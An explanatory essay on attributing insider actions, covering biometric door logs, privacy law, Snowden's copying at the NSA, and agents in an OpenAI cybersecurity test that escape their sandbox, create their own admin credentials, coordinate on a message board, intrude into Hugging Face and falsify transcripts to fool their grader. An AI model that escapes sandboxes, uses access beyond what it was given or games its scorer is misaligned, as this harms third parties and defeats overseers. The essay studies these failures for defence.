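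The rates also give an estimate of how far to trust an entry. Suppose, for illustration, that one attempt in 100 comes from a colleague with a borrowed badge. At a badge-only door with 2,000 entries a day, one entry in 100 then carries the wrong name, or 20 a day. With a fingerprint check at the two limits above, accepted impostors make up 0.01 × 0.0001 of all attempts and accepted rightful holders 0.99 × 0.999. About one entry in a million would then carry the wrong name, or one every 500 days.

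That figure applies to impostors who present their own finger, not to someone with a moulded copy of the right one, so better readers also test whether the sample comes from a living person. People leave fingerprints on cups and door handles, and they cannot change them after a theft. NIST's guideline therefore does not treat a biometric as a secret, and accepts it only together with a physical credential such as a key or card. The reader also does not count how many people pass once the door is open, a weakness that entry vestibules address.

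A fingerprint check would have come too late to stop Ding's uploads. He made the main ones from his own account between May 2022 and May 2023, and he sent the last 66 files two days before someone else first scanned his badge. The check would have prevented the three false entries that made him appear to be at the office in December. But the log would then have shown no entries for him, and a week without entries may only mean that an employee is working from home.

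### Biometric entry at AI developers

The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had introduced fingerprint scans for access to certain areas of its offices. The scans were part of a wider tightening of security against espionage. OpenAI also kept some technology on isolated systems and limited which employees knew about sensitive projects. For the reasons above, how much the scans help depends on whether the readers check a finger against one badge or search the whole staff, and on what happens after a refusal. OpenAI has not published these details.

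Biometrics are better established in data centres. Google's infrastructure security overview lists biometric identification among the layers of physical security at its own data centres. Microsoft, whose Azure data centres OpenAI has used for years, says people who enter must pass two-factor authentication with biometrics before going further inside.

That puts the strongest door checks where few researchers ever go. The machines that store model weights are in the data centre, but the people who work with the weights mostly reach them over a network, from an office or from home. The intern used an office entrance, where the indictment describes badge readers, guards and cameras but does not mention biometrics. OpenAI has fingerprint scans in its offices, so they cover at least some of the rooms where people log in.

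### Limits in privacy law

An employer that wants to collect fingerprints to improve its logs must comply with privacy law. Illinois has the strictest well-known statute in the United States, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. Under the act, before collecting biometric data, a company must tell people in writing what it will collect, why and for how long, and get their written release. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data no later than three years after its last interaction with the person. People can sue without waiting for a regulator, for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per reckless or intentional one.

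These sums can grow quickly at a door that people use every day. *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023) concerned staff at a restaurant chain who scanned their fingerprints to see pay records and use company computers. The Illinois Supreme Court held that each scan could count as a separate violation. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. The legislature amended the act in 2024 so that repeated scans of the same person by the same method count as one violation for damages.

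Texas requires notice and consent but leaves enforcement to its attorney general. It also presumes that an employer's security reason for keeping a fingerprint ends when the employee leaves, and sets a deadline for then destroying the fingerprint. In California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, the consumer privacy law also protects employees and treats biometric data used for identification as sensitive.

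The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation forbids the use of biometric data to identify people uniquely unless an exception applies. Consent is one exception, but regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employers. In February 2024 the UK's regulator, applying the British version of the same rules, ordered Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to check staff attendance at 38 leisure centres. Staff had no clear alternative, and the regulator thought that ID cards or fobs would have been enough. A laboratory guarding model weights has a stronger argument that biometrics are necessary than a leisure centre checking attendance, but it would have more trouble defending the use of the same scans to enforce office attendance.

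Deletion rules can also limit investigators, because a door log may outlast the fingerprint template by years. An investigator can then see that the system matched a former employee's finger on a given morning, but can no longer test the match.

### After the door has opened

A biometric check links a person to a reader at one moment. If Mara Lind's laboratory had fitted a fingerprint reader, her door entry at 09:02:11 would be excellent evidence that she was there, but every later line in the table would be unchanged.

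The laboratory could require her fingerprint again when she logs on and before any copy of the weights is made. Each check would strengthen another link between a credential and a person, but would also cause more refusals and interruptions. None of these checks would pass her name to the job scheduler, which accepted the job from agent-runner.

The laboratory also can't enrol agent-runner biometrically, because a program has no fingerprint. Instead, somebody has to register the program, name a person responsible for it and issue it a credential. The record of these steps is the closest thing a program has to a biometric template.

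## Automated copying under a person's account at the NSA

Between July 2012 and May 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the US National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii, copied a very large number of classified files with ordinary download software. The software ran under Snowden's account and was not registered as a separate user, so the logs would correctly show his name both for files that a script fetched and for files that he opened himself. But the logs did not link the copying to a task that the NSA had given him.

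Journalists began publishing the documents on 5 June 2013, and Snowden identified himself as their source four days later. The United States charged him with espionage-related crimes, and he went to live in Russia.

The fullest official account is the House Intelligence Committee's partly declassified *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016). To avoid interfering with a future trial, the committee's staff did not interview Snowden or his co-workers, and relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with the co-workers. The review is openly hostile to Snowden. Its technical description matches most of the press reports, but its claims about his dealings with colleagues need more caution.

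### The tools and the number of files

Snowden arrived in Hawaii at the end of March 2012 as a systems administrator employed by Dell. His work included moving large numbers of files between SharePoint servers, where NSA staff stored and shared documents. He began the mass downloads on 12 July with two programs, wget and DownThemAll, which the NSA kept on its classified networks for administrators. Both can fetch long lists of files unattended over a slow connection. Snowden supplied the list of addresses. He wrote a short script to generate the list when an internal site numbered its pages in order.

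*Snowden used low-cost tool to best NSA*, a shortened New York Times report in The Durango Herald, quotes a senior intelligence official who called the process "quite automated" and doubted that anyone had sat at a machine downloading the files one after another. The volume of documents also suggests automation. The committee's figure of 1.5 million documents, spread over the 311 days before Snowden flew to Hong Kong, comes to about 4,800 a day. Opening all 1.5 million by hand, at ten seconds each, would have taken two years of full-time work.

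Accounts differ on how selective Snowden was. Time, citing the same New York Times report, says he used a web crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, and apparently set it to look for particular subjects. The committee says the two tools took everything they reached. Both may be true of different stages, because he later searched colleagues' personal drives for documents of interest. Search terms matter for attribution because they are evidence of what the person using the tool wanted. They also apparently helped the NSA work out which files he had, according to Redmondmag's *Web Crawler Helped Snowden Find Classified NSA Files in SharePoint* (2014).

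The total number of files is also an estimate. The New York Times reported 1.7 million, and in early 2014 senior officials admitted that they did not know the number. US counterintelligence officials later sorted the documents into groups. One group consisted of unpublished files that, based on forensic analysis, Snowden "would have collected" while collecting the published ones. That inference is reasonable because the tool worked through whole folders, but it is weaker evidence that he took every file out of the building.

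### Why the copying looked like work

The downloads did not trigger an alert for abnormal network traffic, because Snowden's job involved transferring large amounts of data. He had permission to move files within the network, but not to take them off it and disclose them. The first stage of taking the files produced the same traffic as his authorized transfers.

A colleague did better than the alerts at noticing signs of Snowden's copying. Snowden first stored the files on his personal network drive, and in 2012 a fellow administrator noticed that the drive was far fuller than most and asked what he was doing. Snowden gave an answer that fitted his duties. The New York Times, quoted by Business Insider, reports that he at least once offered "legitimate-sounding explanations" about network maintenance, possibly on the same occasion. Comparing the drives was sensible, but nobody seems to have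 checked his answer against a list of assigned work. Google's investigator made a similar mistake when he accepted Linwei Ding's explanation and closed the case.

The New York Times also reported that a crawler would have raised an alarm at the NSA's Maryland headquarters, but that the Hawaii site had not yet received the necessary monitoring. Redmondmag adds that the NSA rarely uses crawlers, which makes the lack of an alarm harder to excuse. But if administrators had wget for legitimate purposes, finding it on the network proved little. A better signal would have been one account requesting thousands of pages in numerical order. The committee lists automatic detection of malicious scraping among the simple changes that would have greatly reduced the loss or prevented it.

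In August 2012, Snowden requested a full desktop computer used only to operate a virtual desktop on a server, and he exploited this setup to get files out. The NSA logged every action on its conventional desktops while they were connected to the network. The hybrid setup left a loophole, but the government has redacted the description of it from the published review.

In March 2013 Snowden moved to a job with Booz Allen Hamilton that gave him access to more documents, but his new desk had no such workstation. He therefore drove 20 minutes back to his old building after hours to remove files. His new job gave him no reason to go there. If the building logged entries, comparing the log with his job assignment would have revealed these unexplained visits, which the traffic data did not show.

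### The dispute over colleagues' credentials

The committee says that Snowden asked several co-workers for their security credentials so that he could reach information that they could access and he could not. If he used a co-worker's credentials, the access records named the co-worker instead of him, just as the badge log named Ding when the intern scanned Ding's badge.

In November 2013 Reuters cited an unnamed source who said that Snowden might have persuaded 20 to 25 colleagues to give him their logins and passwords. In an online question session the following January, Snowden called the report "simply wrong" and denied having stolen passwords or tricked anyone into handing them over, according to ABC News' *Edward Snowden Denies 'Stealing' NSA Co-Workers' Passwords* (2014).

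Within three weeks the NSA (2014) gave Congress a more specific account. A civilian employee had let Snowden use his PKI certificate, a password-protected digital credential issued to a single person. At Snowden's request, the employee typed the password at Snowden's terminal, and Snowden captured it without the employee's knowledge. The NSA revoked the employee's clearance in November 2013, and he resigned the following January.

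Time's *NSA Memo Says Snowden Tricked Colleague to Get Password* (2014) treats the memo as support for the reports of theft, but the memo supports some parts of those reports better than others. The employee's admission that he shared his certificate is credible because it ended his career at the agency, but he had an obvious interest in adding that Snowden deceived him. The memo also describes only one civilian, not 25 colleagues. Snowden could have used this man's certificate and still be right that Reuters had the story wrong, although his broader denial and the memo can't both be true.

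### What the NSA changed, and what auditors found

In June 2013 the NSA began drawing up a set of security measures, eventually 40, known as Secure-the-Net. They required two-person access to data centres and machine rooms (a form of two-person integrity), a second stage of authentication for administrators, and locked server racks. Another required two people to take part in any transfer to removable media such as USB drives, which is closer to dual authorization. Congress separately told the NSA to apply a two-person rule to its most powerful administrators.

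At Congress's request, the Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) examined seven of the 40 measures. Auditors visited four sites, in Washington, Texas, Utah and North Carolina, but did not visit Hawaii. The four sites were not a statistical sample. A redacted version of the report came out in June 2017 after a Freedom of Information Act request (Government Executive, 2017).

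| Measure | Auditors' verdict | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| New model for system administration | Done | Tiers that limit each administrator's rights to assigned tasks |
| Count the administrators | Done | NSA removed higher access from people who did not need it |
| Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly done | Unlocked racks at three of the four sites; no guidance on managing keys |
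| Two-stage authentication | Partly done | Some high-risk administrators not covered |
| Technology to oversee privileged users | Not effective | Monitoring did not cover all of them |
| Fewer privileged users | Not effective | No reliable starting figure; numbers then rose |
| Fewer people allowed to move data on removable media | Not effective | Starting list corrupted; numbers then rose |

The most instructive failure was that the NSA did not reduce its number of privileged users. Before the leak, it listed these users in a spreadsheet kept by hand, which it no longer had when the auditors asked for it. It then withdrew privileged access from some users and made them reapply. This gave the NSA its first usable count, but it reported the result as a reduction, and the number of privileged users kept growing. In June 2015, the NSA told Congress that 34 of the 40 measures were complete. The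 Department of Defense Inspector General found that some measures the agency considered finished were only partly complete.

The NSA called its progress "a good news story" and objected that nobody could eliminate insider risk. It also said it had acted urgently, and it asked the auditors to reword a passage about its lack of planning. The auditors accepted that some haste was understandable and that risk would remain, but they did not change the report. Both positions are fair. The audit checked whether the NSA had completed its own measures, not whether another insider like Snowden would have succeeded.

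Locked racks and paired access to machine rooms protect against someone who tampers with a server, but Snowden worked from a desk. A second stage of authentication might have made a captured password useless, depending on what it required. The measures closest to his method were monitoring of privileged users and tighter control of removable media. The auditors judged the monitoring ineffective, along with the attempt to cut the number of people allowed to carry data out.

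### How an insider-threat programme works

US agencies already had orders to look for people like Snowden. President Obama signed Executive Order 13587 in October 2011, after Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, gave military and diplomatic files to WikiLeaks. It requires agencies with classified networks to run programmes for deterring and detecting insider threats. The minimum standards for those programmes followed in November 2012, four months after Snowden's first mass downloads. The House committee later directed the NSA and six other agencies to fully implement the standards on their most sensitive networks by October 2014.

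Under the standards, each agency names a senior official to run the programme and trains its employees to recognise warning signs. It also monitors what users do on classified networks. It gives a central team of analysts access to personnel, security and counterintelligence files so that they can combine information that would otherwise stay in separate offices.

A 2014 directive of the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets rules for classified US systems, calls for user activity monitoring that can record keystrokes, screen images and the content of applications such as email, and can follow a document after someone renames or moves it. Agencies must be able to attribute the data to a specific user. Such monitoring can also distinguish a person from a tool running under the same account. For example, thousands of file requests with hardly any keystrokes between them suggest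 that a script is making them.

Analysts then need a baseline, a description of normal activity to compare new activity with. They can compare a user with her own past activity or with people who do the same job. Snowden had been in Hawaii for only about three and a half months when he began copying, so a baseline of his own activity built later would have included the copying. Other administrators also moved files in bulk, so his transfers might not have stood out from theirs.

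Most alerts flag innocent people, so analysts also check other records. Suppose an agency has 30,000 employees, three of them thieves, and an alert for large transfers flags all three thieves and 1% of everyone else. Analysts must then examine about 300 innocent people. Suppose a second sign, such as visits to a building where the employee has no work, also appears in all three thieves and 1% of innocent employees. If the two signs are unrelated, only about three innocent people will show both. In practice the signs often occur together, since an administrator repairing servers at night may trigger both without doing anything wrong.

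Snowden's personnel history contained information that might have helped. The CIA, his former employer, refused him access to its information in 2010. A contractor reviewed his background in 2011 without verifying his CIA employment or speaking to his supervisors there, who could have passed on the agency's concerns. In June 2012 an NSA manager rebuked him for copying a senior executive into an argument about a faulty software update, and the mass downloads began 20 days later. The committee puts much weight on the rebuke, but its judgment relies heavily on hindsight, since many people quarrel with a manager without stealing anything.

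The *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats*, from the CERT Division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, applies similar methods outside government. Its seventh edition (2022) contains 22 practices, including setting baselines for networks and employees, controlling privileged users more closely and correlating several data sources. It also recommends least privilege (giving people only the rights their work needs) and separation of duties (dividing a sensitive task so that no one can complete it alone). Some of its advice is about management, such as reducing stress and dealing with grievances early.

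AI may do part of the correlating. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat Mitigation*, Baweja, Barr and Murphy (2025) consider using it at nuclear facilities to monitor continuously and find patterns across several systems. They warn that data on real insiders is scarce and that the software gives attackers another target.

### The AI agent as an insider

Snowden's tools followed his list, so investigators could treat whatever wget did as his own act. An AI agent chooses some of its steps, so it could itself be the insider. Paul Martin, a former director of security for the UK Parliament, and Sarah Mercer, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, make this case in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (RUSI Journal, 2025). They define a human insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and argue that the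 definition still works if "entity" replaces "person".

The same variables can describe human and AI insiders. An insider may act deliberately or unwittingly, alone or under outside influence, and openly or covertly. The harmful tendency may exist before the organisation grants access or develop later. The insider's level of access limits the damage it can do. For an AI system, outside influence could mean injected instructions, and a harmful tendency could develop later through new data or edited prompts.

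The defences fall into two main groups, vetting before access is granted and controls afterwards, both supported by governance and culture. Martin and Mercer accept that none of the usual vetting checks transfers directly, since a model has no debts, criminal record or suspicious travel. They suggest substitutes such as test results, published documentation and the model's origin. Once agents have access, employers can apply behaviour monitoring and data loss prevention to them much as they do to staff.

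Their evidence that AI insiders already exist is thin. It consists mainly of experiments, such as one in which a model traded on an inside tip and hid its reasons, and they point out that such results need not involve intent as people understand it. But the argument doesn't depend on intent, because an organisation that gives an agent access to its files has to limit the harm from a malfunction as well as from a plot.

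Motive and life events are the hardest parts to apply to agents. A rebuke or a sudden debt may prompt an investigator to look again at an employee, but an agent has no equivalent. Punishment doesn't work as well on agents either. The NSA employee who shared his certificate lost his clearance, which presumably made his colleagues more careful. Revoking an agent's key stops that agent but gives others no reason to behave differently. Martin and Mercer aim deterrence at outsiders who might manipulate an agent. A laboratory could also hold the agent's operator responsible, if it can tell from its records who that is.

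Least privilege transfers best to AI agents, because a laboratory can give an agent rights for one task and remove them afterwards without causing resentment or harming a career. Martin and Mercer want agents designed to avoid privilege creep, the gradual build-up of access that people acquire as they change jobs. They also note that an agent might persuade a manager that it needs more access. The obstacle that Booth and colleagues identified remains, because nobody can list in advance every right an agent will need. The NSA audit points to a more basic problem, since an organisation has to count the privileges it has granted before it can reduce them.

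### Identical copies and new versions

Separation of duties depends on the second party failing independently of the first. Suppose that each of two reviewers wrongly approves a harmful request with probability p, and that ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. Both approve it with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two reviewers each fail on 1% of requests and their mistakes are unrelated, both fail on about one request in 10,000. A correlation of 0.1 raises that to about one in 900. If the reviewers are copies of one model with the same instructions and the same input, the correlation may be close to 1, in which case the second approval adds almost no protection. Two people's mistakes can also be correlated, as the colleague who lent Snowden his certificate showed, but people don't share one set of weights.

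Copies also change what vetting achieves. If one person in 1,000 is a thief whom vetting misses, a laboratory with 1,000 employees should expect to employ about one, and a two-person rule will usually pair him with someone honest. If one model in 1,000 has a dangerous fault that testing misses, a laboratory running 1,000 copies of one model will probably have no faulty agents, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all of them are faulty. The expected number of faulty agents is the same as the expected number of thieves, but pairing agents gives no protection if every copy is faulty. However, one thorough test covers every copy, and Martin and Mercer point out that developers can run huge numbers of automated tests.

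They propose having models from different vendors check one another, and compare this to colleagues noticing a problem. They do not discuss identical copies, but their proposal would reduce the shared faults. Some would probably remain, because vendors train on overlapping data. Other faults come from what an agent has read rather than its weights. When an agent asks to copy files because of a hidden instruction in a document, even an identical copy might object if the laboratory shows it only the request.

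An agent's baseline can also become outdated overnight when the laboratory installs a new model, whereas an employee's habits usually change slowly. The new version may call other tools, read more files or divide a job into more steps. Analysts who keep the old baseline will get false alarms, but if they start a new one, they risk accepting a harmful habit as normal from the first day. If a baseline takes 30 days to build and a new version arrives every 60 days, the laboratory would spend half its time without a finished baseline. Martin and Mercer warn of added risk when an upgrade gets less scrutiny than the original model. The laboratory could run the new version on recorded tasks before giving it real access, and compare its actions with those of the old one.

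A baseline of normal activity for the task would stay valid longer than one for the agent. Preparing a test on cluster B should involve certain directories and a certain amount of data whichever model does the work, so copying an unneeded terabyte would stand out. Working hours and automation would be much less informative. Bruce Ivins's late nights attracted attention because people normally go home, and Snowden needed an excuse for bulk copying, but an agent may routinely work at night and copy in bulk as part of its job. Even with a good task baseline, analysts need to know which agent did which task, and when several agents share a credential, the record identifies only the group.

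## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI had a large-scale problem with shared credentials in the summer of 2026. Many of its agents used the same credential on an internal server, which they turned into a message board. About 700 of these agents then took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days but could not tell who was responsible. OpenAI did not know that its own agents were involved until 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended.

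The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI describes in its technical report of 26 August how the agents left the sandbox, the test's isolated environment, and gained administrator rights on systems at both companies. Most of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist at long tasks and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

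OpenAI also let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour: two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, and METR published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI set the period the investigation could cover and could redact non-public information. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six closely matched questions METR had published earlier, and OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI did not pay the researchers but gave them free use of its models for the analysis.

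### One credential for many agents

Agents in the sandbox needed software packages, and OpenAI had them fetch these from an internal package server rather than from the internet. By design, many research jobs used the same credential on that server. This was reasonable for the server's original purpose of distributing software, since it hardly mattered which agent requested a package. Separate credentials would also have taken work to issue and withdraw, as the July tests alone launched tens of thousands of agents.

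The shared credential began to matter in May, when agents started using it to leave notes for one another on the server. They did not exploit any flaw to do this. Because the agents shared the credential, a log entry for a note could not show which of them had written it. NIST's remedy for group accounts would have required each agent to have its own identity.

A shared credential also prevents an administrator who suspects one agent from revoking its access without cutting off all the others, which gives the administrator a reason to hesitate.

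OpenAI lists "insufficient attribution or visibility into a model's network actions" among the risks that the sandbox's controls were supposed to address. The shared credential made attribution harder on one of the few services the agents could reach.

On 26 June the agents gained administrator rights on the package server, and within 22 minutes they had created two accounts with those rights. Unlike a shared credential, an account created this way puts a distinct name in the log, such as minizfe78, but nobody requested the account, approved it or answers for it. NIST's control IA-4 relies on the organisation assigning its own identifiers. An investigator who looked up minizfe78 in OpenAI's staff and service records would presumably have found nothing.

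Responders discovered an unauthorised account on 5 July, took the server offline and replaced it. Agents later gained administrator rights on the new server too, and on 20 July responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. The number of agents responsible may not have been 22, because the agents routinely posted credentials on the message board and any number of them could have used one account.

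By 13 July agents were also creating their own administrator credentials, which the server accepted as genuine. Six days later, agents running on a different internal model used material the earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access. In both cases the server's authentication check worked as designed, although no person had issued the credentials. An investigator who traced the credentials in the second case would have found agents from another test run, which had never been entitled to the access they passed on.

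OpenAI had stopped giving the shared credential to new jobs on 5 and 6 July, before the intrusion, but this did not restore attribution. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents set up a new message board on the rebuilt server. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a summary of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, describes the new channel as unauthenticated. If so, the server no longer recorded even the single name it had previously recorded for everybody.

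### The warnings in May and June

OpenAI's staff had already linked odd activity to agents before the intrusion. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* treats that decision as one of several missed warnings.

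The June investigation largely succeeded at attribution. It traced an alert to a particular test and kind of behaviour, even though the agents shared a credential. The investigation still failed, because the finding did not reach someone who understood its importance and could act on it. According to OpenAI, in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or appreciate what the agents were doing with it.

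The name of the test may even have reassured the staff. People expect a hacking test to produce suspicious traffic, just as the NSA expected an administrator like Snowden to move large numbers of files. A list of the test agents' permitted actions would have been more useful than the name, because it would not have included using the package server to reach other machines.

The agents had taken over the package server the day before the June alert and kept their administrator rights for more than a week. OpenAI discovered the takeover only because the agents generated so much traffic that the server failed late on 4 July.

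### From the intrusion to the match

| Date in July | What happened | Who the intruder was, as far as each company knew |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | Agents work inside Hugging Face's production systems until it cuts off their access | Unknown to both |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | Hugging Face: an autonomous agent system, model unknown |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data are affected | No change |
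| 19 | An alert at OpenAI leads staff to agents attacking its internal systems | OpenAI sees no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 | The companies compare evidence | Both: probably OpenAI's agents |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses its role | Public |

Hugging Face's access records pointed to the wrong parties. The agents first used credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the internet, including 14 that one agent found on 10 July and posted for the others. The records would have identified those users instead of the agents, much as Google's badge log identified Ding. The agents also worked from a computing environment that somebody else had rented from Modal, a cloud company, so the network addresses would have led to that environment. Once inside Hugging Face's systems, the agents used the credentials of its own services.

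Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company did not know which model had powered the agents. It considered a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed and an openly available model without safeguards, but did not mention the possibility of a test run by a developer. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported the intrusion on 20 July, still without naming an operator.

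OpenAI enquired on 17 July as a possible victim, although its own servers held evidence of the intrusion. This shows how little the two sets of records had in common. The alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July was about unusual activity by identities associated with the package server. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the test at 17:37.

The next day they examined files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside storage service and found Hugging Face credentials. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could withdraw the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. Its investigators had also found the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account.

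The credentials alone would have been weak evidence, since several thieves can obtain the same leaked credential. OpenAI says only that this match raised the possibility that the companies were investigating the same incident. The hostname is stronger evidence because it belonged to an internal OpenAI system that an unrelated intruder would have had little reason to mention. The outside account is also strong evidence because each company had found it separately, and together these matches make coincidence very unlikely.

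The agents left all three clues behind, and none was an identity in an access record. If the agents had used a new storage account for each target and kept the hostname out of their commands, they might have left nothing to match. It is unclear when Hugging Face found the hostname. If it already had it on 17 July, asking OpenAI could have settled the matter three days earlier. Researchers are working on protocols for tracing an agent to its operator, which would make such requests routine.

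The agents first obtained data from Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, so OpenAI took nine days to establish its responsibility. It spent little more than a day of that investigating, starting with the alert on 19 July, and was not looking before then. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that the company's monitoring was inadequate. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion. That is plausible, but an attack is easier to detect in old data once one knows what it looked like.

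### How the delay compares with others in 2026

Companies usually announce such incidents some time after discovering them, so the announcement date is a poor measure of how long attribution took. The following table gives the discovery and announcement dates separately.

| Incident | Began | Operator discovered it | Public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message board at OpenAI | 12 May | About 26 May | 5 August |
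| First takeover of OpenAI's package server | 26 June | 5 July | By 5 August |
| Intrusion into Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 16 July, without OpenAI's name; 21 July with it |
| Takeover of an OpenAI computing cluster | 19 July | 19 July | By 5 August |
| Anthropic's models in three outside organisations | April at the earliest | Between April and 30 July | 30 July |

The Anthropic dates come from Anadolu Agency (2026), *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, which reports that the misconfigured tests went back to April. The gap of up to four months includes both the time Anthropic took to discover the breaches and any time it then waited before announcing them, so it is only an upper limit on the delay in attribution. Such a gap can be much longer than the time taken to discover an incident. For example, OpenAI discovered the takeover of its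 cluster on the day it happened, but up to 17 days passed before the public heard of it.

Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July, about two days after they first took data from its systems. It noticed the intrusion much faster than OpenAI did, although OpenAI had the agents' complete instructions and reasoning. Hugging Face's task was easier in one respect, because a stranger reading its credentials is already suspicious, while OpenAI had to distinguish forbidden hacking from the hacking it had asked for.

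Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has a list of 44 cases of misbehaviour by major developers' agents, such as escaping from a test, fabricating results or doing something the user did not want. METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases.

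### How Hugging Face reconstructed the actions

Hugging Face says it recovered the agents' actions from logs in the outside sandbox they had used, then matched them to its own platform logs (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). Having both is valuable because the sandbox logs record the commands at their source and the platform logs record their effects.

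Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, presents the results. The company's animated replay of the same events counts 17,613 actions, which investigators grouped into about 6,280 clusters. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number for each day:

| Date in July | Actions | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
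| 9 | 3,779 | 21% |
| 10 | 1,135 | 6% |
| 11 | 7,677 | 44% |
| 12 | 3,892 | 22% |
| 13 | 1,130 | 6% |

More than a quarter of the actions came on 9 and 10 July, before the agents had taken anything from Hugging Face's production systems. These actions were preparations, such as setting up a base in the outside sandbox. Fortune (2026) also reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed. The total therefore measures how much the agents attempted, but it is a poor measure of how much damage they did.

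Hugging Face used AI to analyse the logs. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the material because it was full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own machines. The company says the analysis took hours instead of days, and that the stolen credentials in the logs never left its systems.

The reconstruction shows what happened but does not separate the agents from one another. Hugging Face's investigators write of "the agent", as if one attacker had taken all the actions. That is a natural reading of the records, because many programs used the same stolen credentials and the same outside sandbox. Finding out how many agents there were required OpenAI's records.

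### How METR counted the agents

METR worked from two sources at OpenAI. The first was a copy of the main message board, where the agents had left about 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files, and the researchers pieced the entries together into some 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages, with a few thousand more they could not classify. The second was a set of transcripts, each recording one agent's written reasoning and actions.

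OpenAI searched the transcripts of its ExploitGym runs from 7 to 13 July for the location of the message board followed by "zz", the letters with which agents began their messages. The search returned 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure of about 1,200 agents comes from this search. It is a count of runs whose transcripts mention the board, so it could miss agents that communicated in other ways.

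The researchers tested the set by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had written each one. They concluded that agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. The sample is too small to support a much more exact claim. Even if they had traced all 100 messages, 3% of the messages on the board might still have come from outside the set, because a random sample of 100 would include none of them about one time in 20 (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05).

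About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face. METR found that 533 had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and that over 90% of these quickly joined the attack, so about 200 participants must have arrived later. Some may have taken part only briefly.

Tracing a message to a transcript rebuilds part of the attribution chain after the event. METR estimates that this work used $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the researchers had to estimate the action times and check their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Much of this work would have been unnecessary if the server had recorded a run number with every entry, the kind of field that Mara Lind's laboratory also lacked.

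The agents signed their messages with names they had chosen themselves. The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. Another agent with the same task then adopted a similar name and became an important organiser. METR's researchers thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in a project until their third visit, when they learned that it was part of an agent's name. Such names help a reader follow a conversation but cannot prove who wrote a message, so in NIST's terms they are identification without authentication.

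METR's reliance on AI to review the transcripts also makes the reconstruction less trustworthy. The transcripts were so long that METR left much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents under investigation. The researchers caught several errors by the reviewing agents, which in one case overlooked a large amount of data. They saw no sign of deliberate deception but say they might not have detected it. A model from another developer would have been less likely to share the faults of the agents under investigation.

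The agents had also falsified some of the records. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which the record of an action did not match what had happened. The examples it found were small, obvious tests. The agents' written reasoning shows that they were trying to deceive the program that would score their answers. METR found no case aimed at human investigators, but the false entries could mislead them too.

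OpenAI, by contrast, says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of an agent's actions affected the logs that its scoring and monitoring systems use. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless those systems use a different record from the transcripts METR received. METR also cautions that agents could have altered the message board, because they gained further access at OpenAI on 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the board. NIST's advice to keep logs on a separate system is relevant here because the 956 stored secrets that agents read that day included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

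### Motive and authority

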